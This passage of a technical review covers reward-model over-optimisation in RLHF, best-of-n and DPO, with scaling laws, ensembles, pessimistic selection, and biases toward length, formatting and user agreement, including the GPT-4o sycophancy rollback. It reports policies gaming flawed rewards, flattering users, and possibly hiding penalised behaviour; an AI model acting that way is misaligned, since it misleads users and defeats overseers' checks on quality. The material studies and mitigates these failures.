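Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gold reward peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, where the gain is 1 point. By the formula for best-of-n, 4 nats corresponds to about 147 candidates. The gain falls to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million candidates. Best-of-n is therefore a slow way to over-optimise, because each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples.

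For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72, which is a divergence of 7.4 nats. The policy can get that far just by training for longer, since without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The law can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The researchers tried versions without this fault, but these fit worse or needed an extra constant.

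The best-of-n law passed a demanding test. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data up to n = 1,000, then sampled up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and found that the law still held. Several other results matter to anyone building a reward model:

- **Reward model size.** Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards, and β fell smoothly as they grew.
- **Data.** With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, while four times as many comparisons helped substantially.
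- **Policy size.** A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a better position. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold was nearly the same.

The last finding is based on only two policy sizes. It also seems to conflict with NVIDIA's later report that more capable policies increasingly exploit its reward models. Gao and colleagues warn that their scaling laws may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward, which they thought their own models were too weak to do.

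KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same gain, and some of that movement may have nothing to do with the reward. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy reward instead, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

### How far more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September 2026, propose one. In their model, the gain in average gold reward can be no larger than

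σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence allowed between the policy and its starting point, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward. The model assumes one large pool of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution, and a random fraction p of the pool is relevant to each prompt. If p is large, a comparison collected for one prompt is often useful for another, so p represents how well preference data carries over between prompts.

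The proof bounds the gain in two ways, and the smaller bound applies. One bound depends on how far the policy drifts from its starting point. Before optimisation, the policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so the reward of its choice has a standard deviation of at most σ. By a standard inequality, a policy K nats away can then raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This expression is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

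The other bound comes from the limited information in the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses and provide no information about the rest, whose expected quality is therefore average. The policy can do no better than pick the best of the compared responses that suit the prompt, of which there are at most 2pM on average. The expected maximum of N normally distributed values is at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. Substituting 2pM + 1 for N, where the 1 accounts for the option of an average response, gives the second half of the formula.

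Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can nearly reach the bound. Comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses reveals the full ranking of that set, and choosing by that ranking achieves a gain within a factor of about √2 of the maximum when K and the data are both large. They recommend letting K grow in line with ln(pM). A smaller K leaves some of the data's value unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

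For best-of-n, where K is close to ln n − 1, this advice means that the number of candidates can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. Suppose σ is 1 and p is 0.01. With 10,000 comparisons, the data limit is 5.3 nats, or about 550 candidates, and the gain is at most 3.3 points. With 100,000 comparisons, the limit rises to 7.6 nats, or about 5,400 candidates, but the maximum gain is only 3.9 points. Nobody knows p for a real pipeline, so these numbers illustrate the trend and shouldn't be used to choose n.

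The formula explains why gains level off better than it explains why they fall. It is an upper limit that stays flat once K passes the data limit. The proof also uses an ideal proxy, equal to the average gold reward that the comparisons imply, so a policy that maximises it gets, on average, exactly the gold reward the proxy predicts. The decline comes from the errors of real reward models, which the formula leaves out.

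### Testing the law on 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA as the gold standard. They labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons with it and trained proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on those labels. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with many values of n, and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached.

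The peak rose almost linearly with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The relationship also held when the researchers reweighted the responses to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and, with a slightly looser fit, when they added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels.

Growth this slow makes it hard to solve over-optimisation by collecting more labels. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(ln M) by only 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. The gold reward can grow by a different percentage because the fitted line also has an intercept.

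The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. √(ln M) fitted the two larger proxies significantly better with clean labels, but plain ln M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, at 99.0%, and did slightly better with noisy labels. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Part of the gain may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

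Both this study and the one by Gao and colleagues used a neural network as the gold standard instead of people. A network's preferences may be easier for a proxy to learn than human ones, which would make over-optimisation look milder than it is. Both experiments also leave out errors in the standard itself, such as human labellers choosing a response that only looks right.

### DPO over-optimises too

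Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO can also over-optimise, even though it trains without a separate reward model. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. IPO pushes the implied margin between the chosen and rejected responses towards a fixed target, while SLiC stops pushing once the margin is wide enough. The researchers tested each method at seven strengths of the KL constraint and had GPT-4 compare the results with the summaries in the dataset.

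Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference model. With a weak constraint, most runs of the largest model performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation and showed little or none with the largest model.

Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the results confirm the rise and fall more than the particular formula.

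The cause differs from that in reinforcement learning. Cho and colleagues showed that DPO can move probability to responses outside its preference pairs. Suppose a policy can write A, B or C, the reference model treats A and B alike, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. This is true of a policy that writes A and B half the time each, but also of one that almost always writes C, which nobody has judged. When Rafailov and colleagues trained small networks on a toy problem with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

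A developer can't rely on training statistics to spot over-optimisation. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to the win rate. When a reward model has labelled the pairs, its mistakes add a second source of error, since DPO may learn from some wrong labels as well as drift away from the data.

### Penalties and early stopping

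Gao and colleagues tested KL penalties of different strengths in reinforcement learning and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A penalty kept the policy from moving as far, much as stopping training early would have. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably raise the gold reward. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

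A penalty strong enough to prevent the decline can also prevent much of the improvement. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation with a single reward model, which made the final policy notably worse. The penalty applies to every departure from the reference model, whether the new responses are better or only exploit an error in the reward model. This helps explain why some recent pipelines drop the penalty for tasks with a verifier but keep a small one in the stage that uses a reward model.

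Early stopping takes fewer resources but needs an outside measure of quality, such as human comparisons of several saved versions of the policy, because the proxy reward usually keeps rising after quality peaks. The exact stopping point matters little. In the best-of-n example with a peak at 4 nats, any distance between 2.25 and 6.25 nats gives at least 94% of the maximum gain.

### Ensembles of reward models

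Reward models that make different mistakes may not all overrate the same response. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose the five models score response A at 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8, and response B at 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 5.0. B has the higher mean, 1.2 to 1.0, because of the outlier of 5.0. A ranks higher if we use the lowest score, 0.8 to 0.1, or subtract half the variance from the mean, 0.99 to −0.61.

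The set-up followed that of Gao and colleagues. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences, while the proxies had up to 1.3 billion parameters. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They tested best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates, which took about 700 hours of processor time for 1,000 prompts.

In best-of-n sampling, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising its variance showed no over-optimisation, but using the mean did when the labels were noisy. With 44-million-parameter reward models, the ensembles improved the final gold reward over a single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. This penalty did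 not noticeably reduce quality, and a single reward model needed a coefficient 20 times as large.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using real human preferences and a more thorough test of diversity. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on data similar to their training data. But two from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best, on both summaries and chat.

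Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members shared one, and both worked better than a single reward model. Reward hacking persisted, however, because all members of an ensemble had learned from the same preference data and rewarded the same flaws in length and format, which policies then learned.

Averaging the scores of an ensemble of reward models reduces only the errors its members don't share. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1, half of it shared by every member and half independent. Averaging five members cuts the independent part from 0.5 to 0.1, so the total falls to 0.6. If true quality also has a variance of 1, the share of a score lead that reflects true quality rises, on average, from 50% to 62.5%. Even an infinite ensemble would reach only 67%. Taking the lowest score instead of the average doesn't help either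 when every member overrates the same response.

Because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, they also need an adjustment before they can go into an ensemble. If one member scores every response to a prompt 100 points higher than the others do, an ensemble that takes the lowest score will ignore that member. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

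Five reward models also require about five times the computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs from other research that need less, such as one network with several scoring heads, or one with several small sets of added weights, which worked better against reward hacking. Another design averages the weights of several reward models into one, so scoring takes only one pass. These designs may reduce diversity, since Eisenstein and colleagues note that work on added weights and averaging had covered only models with the same pretraining.

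### Softer and more pessimistic selection

A developer who has only one reward model can instead rely less on its top score. Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(s × score), where the developer chooses s. A very large s gives ordinary best-of-n, and s = 0 ignores the scores. From the eight example responses used earlier, which scored from 1.9 down to −2.0, soft best-of-n picks the top one 34% of the time with s = 1 and 60% with s = 2.

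Softening also limits how far selection can move the policy. If scores lie between 0 and R, Aminian and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most

ln[n / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−sR))].

This never exceeds sR, however large n becomes. With R = 1 and s = 2, for instance, the limit is 2 nats, which ordinary best-of-n passes with about 20 candidates.

They tested the method on a 1-billion-parameter model with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and used a language model to judge true quality. With a weak reward model, quality fell when n was large, and soft selection reduced the fall. Their theory predicts that when the reward model is perfect, softening only lowers quality. The method therefore helps most when the developer already suspects that the reward model is poor, and it leaves open how to choose s.

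Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that with an imperfect reward model, ordinary best-of-n must eventually get worse as n grows. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, accepts or rejects sampled responses to imitate the best policy under a penalty based on chi-squared divergence. This penalty rises much faster than KL divergence when a response becomes many times more likely than before. The best policy under a KL penalty raises a response's probability exponentially with its score, whereas under the chi-squared penalty the increase is only proportional to how far the score lies above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0, a response that scores 3 gets three times the boost of one that scores 1, compared with about 55 times under a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.5.

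On GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while that of the pessimistic method levelled off. The pessimistic method also reached a higher peak than best-of-n in several other tests. The developer still has to choose how strong the penalty is, but once that is set, too large an n only wastes computation.

No selection method can fully make up for a policy that rarely writes good responses. Huang and colleagues measure this problem with coverage, the average ratio of the ideal policy's probabilities to the actual policy's. If the actual policy writes good responses 1% of the time, and the ideal policy writes only those responses, in the same proportions, the ratio is 100. In the worst case, any method falls short of the ideal policy by at least a quarter of √(ratio × mean squared error of the reward model). If the reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.1 points,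 this minimum loss is 0.25 points at a ratio of 100 and 0.1 points at a ratio of 16. The same average error can therefore do more harm on hard prompts, where good responses are rare and the method is more likely to select a bad response that the reward model has overrated.

### Choosing n for a dataset

For a developer building a dataset, the most important implications of the best-of-n law concern small n. The table applies the law to two reward models, both with α = 1.

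| Candidates | KL divergence (nats) | Gold gain, better reward model (β = 0.25) | Gold gain, worse reward model (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 | −0.52 |

With the better reward model, 16 candidates give 90% of the largest possible gain with about a ninth of the sampling needed to reach the peak. With the worse one, 16 candidates is slightly past the peak, and 147 would make the selected responses no better than random ones. A modest n is therefore the safer choice for a developer who doesn't know β, since it sacrifices little of the possible gain. The 10 to 30 candidates that Meta used for Llama 3 look sensible by this standard, although the values of α and β here are invented.

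It is better to measure how response quality changes with the number of samples than to guess. The developer can draw 256 responses to each of a few hundred prompts and have the reward model pick the best of the first 4, the first 16, the first 64 and all 256. People then compare the picks without knowing how many responses each was chosen from. If the best of 64 doesn't clearly beat the best of 16, the extra samples aren't worth generating.

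If a strong automatic judge can score every response, a more precise estimate is possible, and both Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues used it. It averages over every possible group of n responses from the same pool, rather than relying on one group. In a pool of eight, the response ranked highest by the reward model wins in 50% of the groups of four, the second in 29%, the third in 14%, the fourth in 6% and the fifth in 1%. Weighting the judge's scores by these percentages gives the expected quality of best-of-4 without drawing new samples.

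The result holds only for the policy and reward model in the test. If the policy learns to reproduce the best of 16 responses exactly, and the developer then takes the best of 16 again with the same reward model, this is equivalent to taking the best of 256 from the original policy. A value of n that is safe for one round may therefore be too large for several, unless the developer retrains the reward model between rounds.

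## Features that reward models wrongly reward

The responses that reward models overrate often share an easily visible feature, such as extra length, bold headings or agreement with the user's opinion. These features are usually reasonable signs of quality at first, but a reward model can lower its training loss by rewarding them even where they add nothing. Selecting responses by reward then favours these features as well as quality. Over-optimisation curves show that quality falls, but not which features the overrated responses share.

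Suppose quality and length vary independently among the responses to a prompt. Quality has a standard deviation of one point, and the reward model adds half a point for each standard deviation of extra length. The best-scoring of 16 responses is on average 0.79 standard deviations longer than a typical one. Its quality is on average 1.58 points above the mean, compared with 1.77 points if the reward model did not reward length. The selected responses are still much better than average, so a developer may not notice the bias. But a policy trained on them also learns to write longer answers, because that is easier to learn than writing better ones.

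Such a bias can come from the labels, if the annotators favoured the feature, or from the reward model's generalisation, if training turns a slight tendency in the labels into a strong rule. Better labels should fix the first problem but may do little about the second.

### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three kinds of preference data: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on answers to technical questions (Stack), and machine-made comparisons of chat replies (RLCD). The average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

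To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, the researchers sorted the responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each band before and after training. Gains within the bands, where length barely varies, made up 53% of the total on Stack, 27% on RLCD and only 2% on WebGPT. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few responses before training were as long as those after it. However, in a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept responses much shorter, gains within the bands still made up only 15% of the total.

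They then replaced the reward model with a formula that considers only length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|.

A reward based only on length, with a target of 156 tokens, gives any 117-token response a score of 0.75. An automatic judge preferred the policy trained on this reward to the SFT model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. For the policy trained on the real reward model, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

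Any preference the judge has for long answers can't fully explain this result, because picking the longest of eight SFT responses produced even longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD, and these won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to lengthen its answers with more description. Whatever the reason, a reward model that can't beat this formula has added little.

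The table compares the bias in the labels with the bias in the reward models. For the last two columns, the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length.

| Dataset | Longer response wins in the labels | Reward model accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Accuracy after balancing | Correlation after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
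| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70.0% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80.0% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

WebGPT's labels favoured longer responses the least, yet its reward model's scores correlated most strongly with length. On RLCD, the correlation hardly fell even after the labels stopped favouring longer responses. The bias starts with the labels, but most of it seems to come from how the reward models generalise from them.

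Training records suggest that the reward model relied on length when it couldn't learn anything deeper from a pair. Its margin stayed near zero for most pairs, which means it had learned little about them. In most of the pairs it ranked confidently and correctly, the longer response was better, while most of its confident mistakes were on pairs in which the shorter response was better.

Scoring responses against written criteria can still reward length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study of rubric-based training in which criteria requiring something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight. Longer responses satisfied more of these criteria, so the policy's responses grew longer.

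### Lists, bold text and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested formatting more directly in *From Lists to Emojis*. They took responses with a particular feature, removed only that feature, and had several judges and reward models compare the two versions. An unbiased scorer should prefer each version about half the time. The table shows how often four of these judges and reward models preferred the version with the feature, across 200 pairs each.

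| Scorer | Bold text | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |

ArmoRM scores several attributes separately, like the multi-attribute regression models NVIDIA built partly to resist length bias. It was nearly neutral about lists and emojis but had the strongest preference for bold text. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that other researchers retrained to remove several biases, though not formatting bias. Its preference for bold text was weaker than FsfairX's, but its preference for lists was stronger, at 84.0% compared with 68.5%.

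Zhang and colleagues then planted a formatting bias in a reward model. They removed every response with bold text or lists from a set of preference data, which left the model with almost no preference for lists (51.0%). They then added pairs that differed only in formatting, with the formatted version marked as better. Roughly 100 list pairs (0.14% of the data) raised the preference for lists to 71.5%, and roughly 500 bold pairs (0.7%) raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88.0%.

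Such a small number of pairs is probably enough because no other pairs in the data contradict them. A reward model that learns to prefer bold text fits the new pairs perfectly and fits the others as well as before, since they contain no bold text. In real data, too, a rare feature may appear in too few pairs for a reward model to learn when the feature improves a response and when it doesn't.

Policy training amplified the bias. Llama-3-8B-Instruct used more bold text and lists after DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring of five responses. This happened with every reward model in the experiment, including the one whose training data contained neither feature. In a separate test with a less biased starting model, one round of DPO on 20,000 prompts increased formatting about as much as a single pass over 60,000. Further rounds on fresh responses increased it well beyond that, and so did PPO.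 Zhang and colleagues argue that a policy can change its formatting more easily than it can improve its content, so repeated training on its own responses leads it to raise its score by adding formatting.

The source of the fault depends on the feature. The bias towards emojis and links comes from GPT-4's preference labels, since votes by human users don't show it. People and GPT-4 both prefer responses with bold text and lists, though some of these responses may be better organised, and the reward model exaggerates that preference. UltraFeedback's labels showed less format bias than those in the other datasets examined, yet a reward model trained on them without any correction preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time.

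### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by endorsing a wrong answer they suggested. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested. In existing human preference data, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one, and optimising against a reward model sometimes made responses less truthful.

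*One Bias After Another* (2026) measures how often five reward models favor an answer because the user suggested it. In the test, the user asks a question and adds "I think the answer is" followed by a suggestion. On questions they otherwise got right, the models switched to favoring the user's suggestion 21.9% to 55.3% of the time on the general-knowledge test MMLU, depending on the model, and 25.2% to 86.9% of the time on multiple-choice school mathematics.

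The labels alone can't explain why agreement reversed the same reward model's preference for the correct answer on 11.7% of the questions in one dataset and 51.0% in another. Agreement may add a similar bonus to the score on every question, which would matter most when the answers' scores are close. A bonus of half a point reverses a lead of 0.3 points for the correct answer but not a lead of two points. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model had fewer reversals than a 0.6-billion-parameter one on all four datasets, which is consistent with this explanation.

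Human labels also favour agreement less uniformly than early work suggested. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three public preference datasets and accounts for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs showed no difference, and the largest gaps often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A reward model trained on such data would be correct to reward agreement when the user is right, but would become sycophantic if it learned to reward agreement regardless of whether the user is right.

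Bad labels can still directly train a reward model to favour flattery. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) planted sycophantic phrases in part of the HelpSteer3 preference data. Of the methods compared, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model generally had the lowest accuracy on natural examples, particularly when much of the data was contaminated. The labels and the reward model's generalisation therefore both contribute to sycophancy, and the evidence doesn't show which matters more.

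### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users complained that the model had become fawning, and OpenAI withdrew the update. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

In a longer account, OpenAI described several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, the changes together weakened the influence of OpenAI's primary reward signal.

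A small increase in the weight of an extra reward signal can reverse an incentive even if the primary reward model hasn't changed. In an invented example, flattery lowers the primary reward by 0.3 points and raises the thumbs-up reward by one point. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery changes the total by −0.04, so training discourages it. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the change is +0.09, so training encourages it.

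The checks before release failed for different reasons. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary of the episode, offline evaluations missed the problem, and testers had instructions to focus on tone and style but none about sycophancy. Some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but good results from A/B tests, which try an update on a small share of users, persuaded OpenAI to launch it. Those tests partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had gone into the new reward, so they couldn't reveal flaws they shared with it.

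OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part". Because the update combined several changes, the new reward signal is a plausible but unproven cause. The episode is stronger evidence that users' immediate approval can mislead the people who decide whether to release a model.

### Finding bad habits during training

The remedies so far require a developer to know which feature to look for. In Dynalize, a method from Baldo and colleagues, a language model writes penalties during training, and the developer doesn't need to know this.

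Every five training steps, the language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent responses, two for each of 16 prompts, along with their scores and whether each was above or below average for its prompt. It looks for flaws in the higher-scoring responses, because training already discourages the lower-scoring ones. It must find each flaw in responses to at least two prompts, and it describes the flaw precisely enough for a judge to check it in a single response. Another check rejects any penalty that overlaps with an existing one.

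A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, acts as the judge. If each listed flaw deducts half a point, a response that scores 2.0 but has two of them drops to 1.0, below a response that scores 1.4 and has none. A penalty stays on the list until no response in a step triggers it. New penalties are written in the background while training continues.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on each of two tasks. For clinical counselling, the policy wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient. For creative writing, it wrote short stories, and the reward model had learned from readers' preferences. MindEval rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench rates stories from 0 to 100.

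| Measure | Reward model only | With Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
| MindEval, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| MindEval, step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| EQ-Bench, best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| EQ-Bench, step 200 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Reward model's score late in training, counselling | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Reward model's score late in training, stories | 12.19 | 10.93 |

Training on the reward model alone produced higher reward-model scores but lower scores on both benchmarks. Stopping early would have avoided the decline, but even the best checkpoint trained without penalties did worse than the final checkpoint trained with them.

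The method found 20 flaws in counselling replies, including stacking several questions in one reply and explaining techniques that the patient hadn't asked about. After training on the reward model alone, over 90% of replies had at least one of these flaws, and the average reply had more than four. About 60% of replies began with "Okay". In creative writing, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A single reply that starts with "Okay" or a single story about a galaxy is harmless, so a reward model that scores one response at a time is unlikely to penalise it.

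Habits also spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model doesn't score. The share of reasoning texts naming the Reddit forum that supplied the story prompts rose from 1% to 59%.

GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, so it might have favoured policies that avoided the flaws it had described. Two other language models rated the same counselling conversations and found similar or larger gains, which makes this bias less likely. However, the main result for each task compares only two training runs, and language models played the patients and gave all the ratings. Ratings by clinicians would be stronger evidence that the replies had improved.

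### Retraining on the discovered flaws

Baldo and colleagues tried replacing the penalties with a one-time repair of a counselling reward model. They paired high-scoring replies that had none of the listed flaws with replies to the same prompts that had at least one, and added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 or so.

The retrained reward model was no harder to exploit than the original. Its score kept rising during training, while the MindEval score rose and then fell. Retraining changed its accuracy on test pairs only from 78.48% to 78.61%, so an accuracy test would have shown little about whether the retraining had worked. Adding Dynalize to the retrained reward model again gave better results than the reward model alone.

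Baldo and colleagues describe the flaws in this second run as mostly different from the earlier ones. Some look new, such as one-word sign-offs like "Night.", which may be an overcorrection after so many pairs that penalised wordiness. But stacked questions and long restatements of the patient's words appear on both lists, so the retraining seems not to have removed all the flaws it targeted. Letting the policy continue its own conversations for up to four replies, so that the reward model's input would include repeated habits, didn't prevent the decline either.

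### Forecasting the effect of an edit

Baldo and colleagues needed another training run to learn that their repair had failed. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to predict the effect of such a change before training.

Forecasting how an edit to the reward model will change the average amount of a feature requires only responses from the current policy and scores from the old and new reward models. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, so early on, the average amount of any feature changes in proportion to its covariance with the score among responses to the same prompt. The edit's effect on the feature is therefore proportional to the feature's covariance with the change in score.

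For example, suppose four responses contain 0, 2, 4 and 6 list items, and the edit changes their scores by −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3. The average number of items is 3 and the average change is 0, so the covariance is

[(−3)(−0.3) + (−1)(−0.1) + (1)(0.1) + (3)(0.3)] / 4 = 0.5.

The covariance is positive, so the policy should write more lists. A scaling constant converts this into an amount.

To test the forecast, Wang and colleagues retrained a reward model on the same pairs with altered labels, raising or lowering the weight it gave to headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of outside resources. They used each of the eight edited versions and an unedited control to train six policies for 200 steps, for a total of 54 runs. They fixed the forecasts before any run began.

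With two of the edited reward models, responses grew so long that many reached the length limit, so a rule set in advance excluded both models from the main analysis. The other six gave 24 combinations of edit and feature. The forecast gave a clear direction for 20 of these, and all 20 predictions were correct. It also explained 82% of the change in headings, list markers and length, though this figure relies on scaling constants fitted to the results. In a stricter test, the researchers kept those constants fixed and replaced the reward model with one of three better ones, and the forecast still explained 66%.

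A simpler method did much worse at predicting changes in length. It deletes a feature from a response, measures how far the score falls, and uses these values to predict the policy's behaviour. It explained 50% of the change overall but only 7% of the change in length. An edit that raises the reward for headings also tends to raise the scores of long responses, because they contain more headings. An edit aimed at one feature can therefore increase another that the developer never meant to reward.

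Predicting quality was harder. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the proxy reward and a gold reward from two Skywork reward models. Over training steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the six edits by their effect on this gap with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77. The edits that had looked best were now among the worst, so a developer who relied on a 30-step trial run would have chosen badly.

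All three real replacements narrowed the gap without reversing the ranking, but formatting and length still increased with each. The gold standard also rewards formatting, since deleting headings and bold text lowered its score more than the proxy's. All the policies had only 1.7 billion parameters, so the forecast needs testing at larger scale.

### Fixing the labels, the reward model or the policy

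A developer can correct a bias in the preference data, in the reward model or in the reward that the policy receives. Balancing the preference data by length worked well in one of Singhal and colleagues' three cases. On Stack, the resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257, and the judge preferred it to the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time. On RLCD, the judge preferred the balanced version only 44% of the time, and on WebGPT, balancing left a reward model that was barely better than chance.

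For formatting, Zhang and colleagues compared deleting every pair with bold text or lists against a reward model with two heads. One head is meant to score quality and the other formatting, and their sum has to predict the preferences. An extra loss,

|correlation of quality score with format count| − correlation of format score with format count,

pushes the influence of formatting into the second head, which the developer can then discard. The table gives each version's preference for formatting and its accuracy on two parts of RewardBench.

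| Method | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists | Hard chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 71.4% | 85.1% |
| Deleting formatted pairs | 49.0% | 52.5% | 64.4% | 81.4% |
| Two heads | 50.5% | 53.0% | 72.8% | 89.7% |

Deletion removed 57% of the data, which probably explains its lower accuracy. Using two heads corrected the bias without that loss, but only after the researchers adjusted the method for features as rare as bold text. The two-head method also requires a feature that a program can count. It may work less well for length, which often reflects quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which both length balancing and two heads reduced overall accuracy and more than doubled the failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

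Removing a reward model's preference for agreement with the user is even less reliable. *One Bias After Another* identifies a direction in the hidden state that separates agreement from disagreement and removes it. On one dataset, this reduced how often a Skywork model favored agreement with the user from 36.5% to 16.0%, but on school mathematics it raised the rate for another model from 75.6% to 88.7%.

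Penalising the policy does not change the reward model. A general length penalty worked poorly for Singhal and colleagues. On RLCD it shortened responses from 94 to 72 tokens, but the judge preferred them to the ordinary policy's only 44% of the time, and on the other two datasets the reward did not rise. Nemotron 3 Nano's adjustment, which compares lengths only among responses to the same prompt, reduced verbosity without a reported loss of accuracy. Dynalize can respond to habits that nobody anticipated, but it needs a judge to read every response and can act only once a habit has appeared. The policy may also learn to hide a penalised behaviour instead of dropping it, which Wang and colleagues note has happened in other research.

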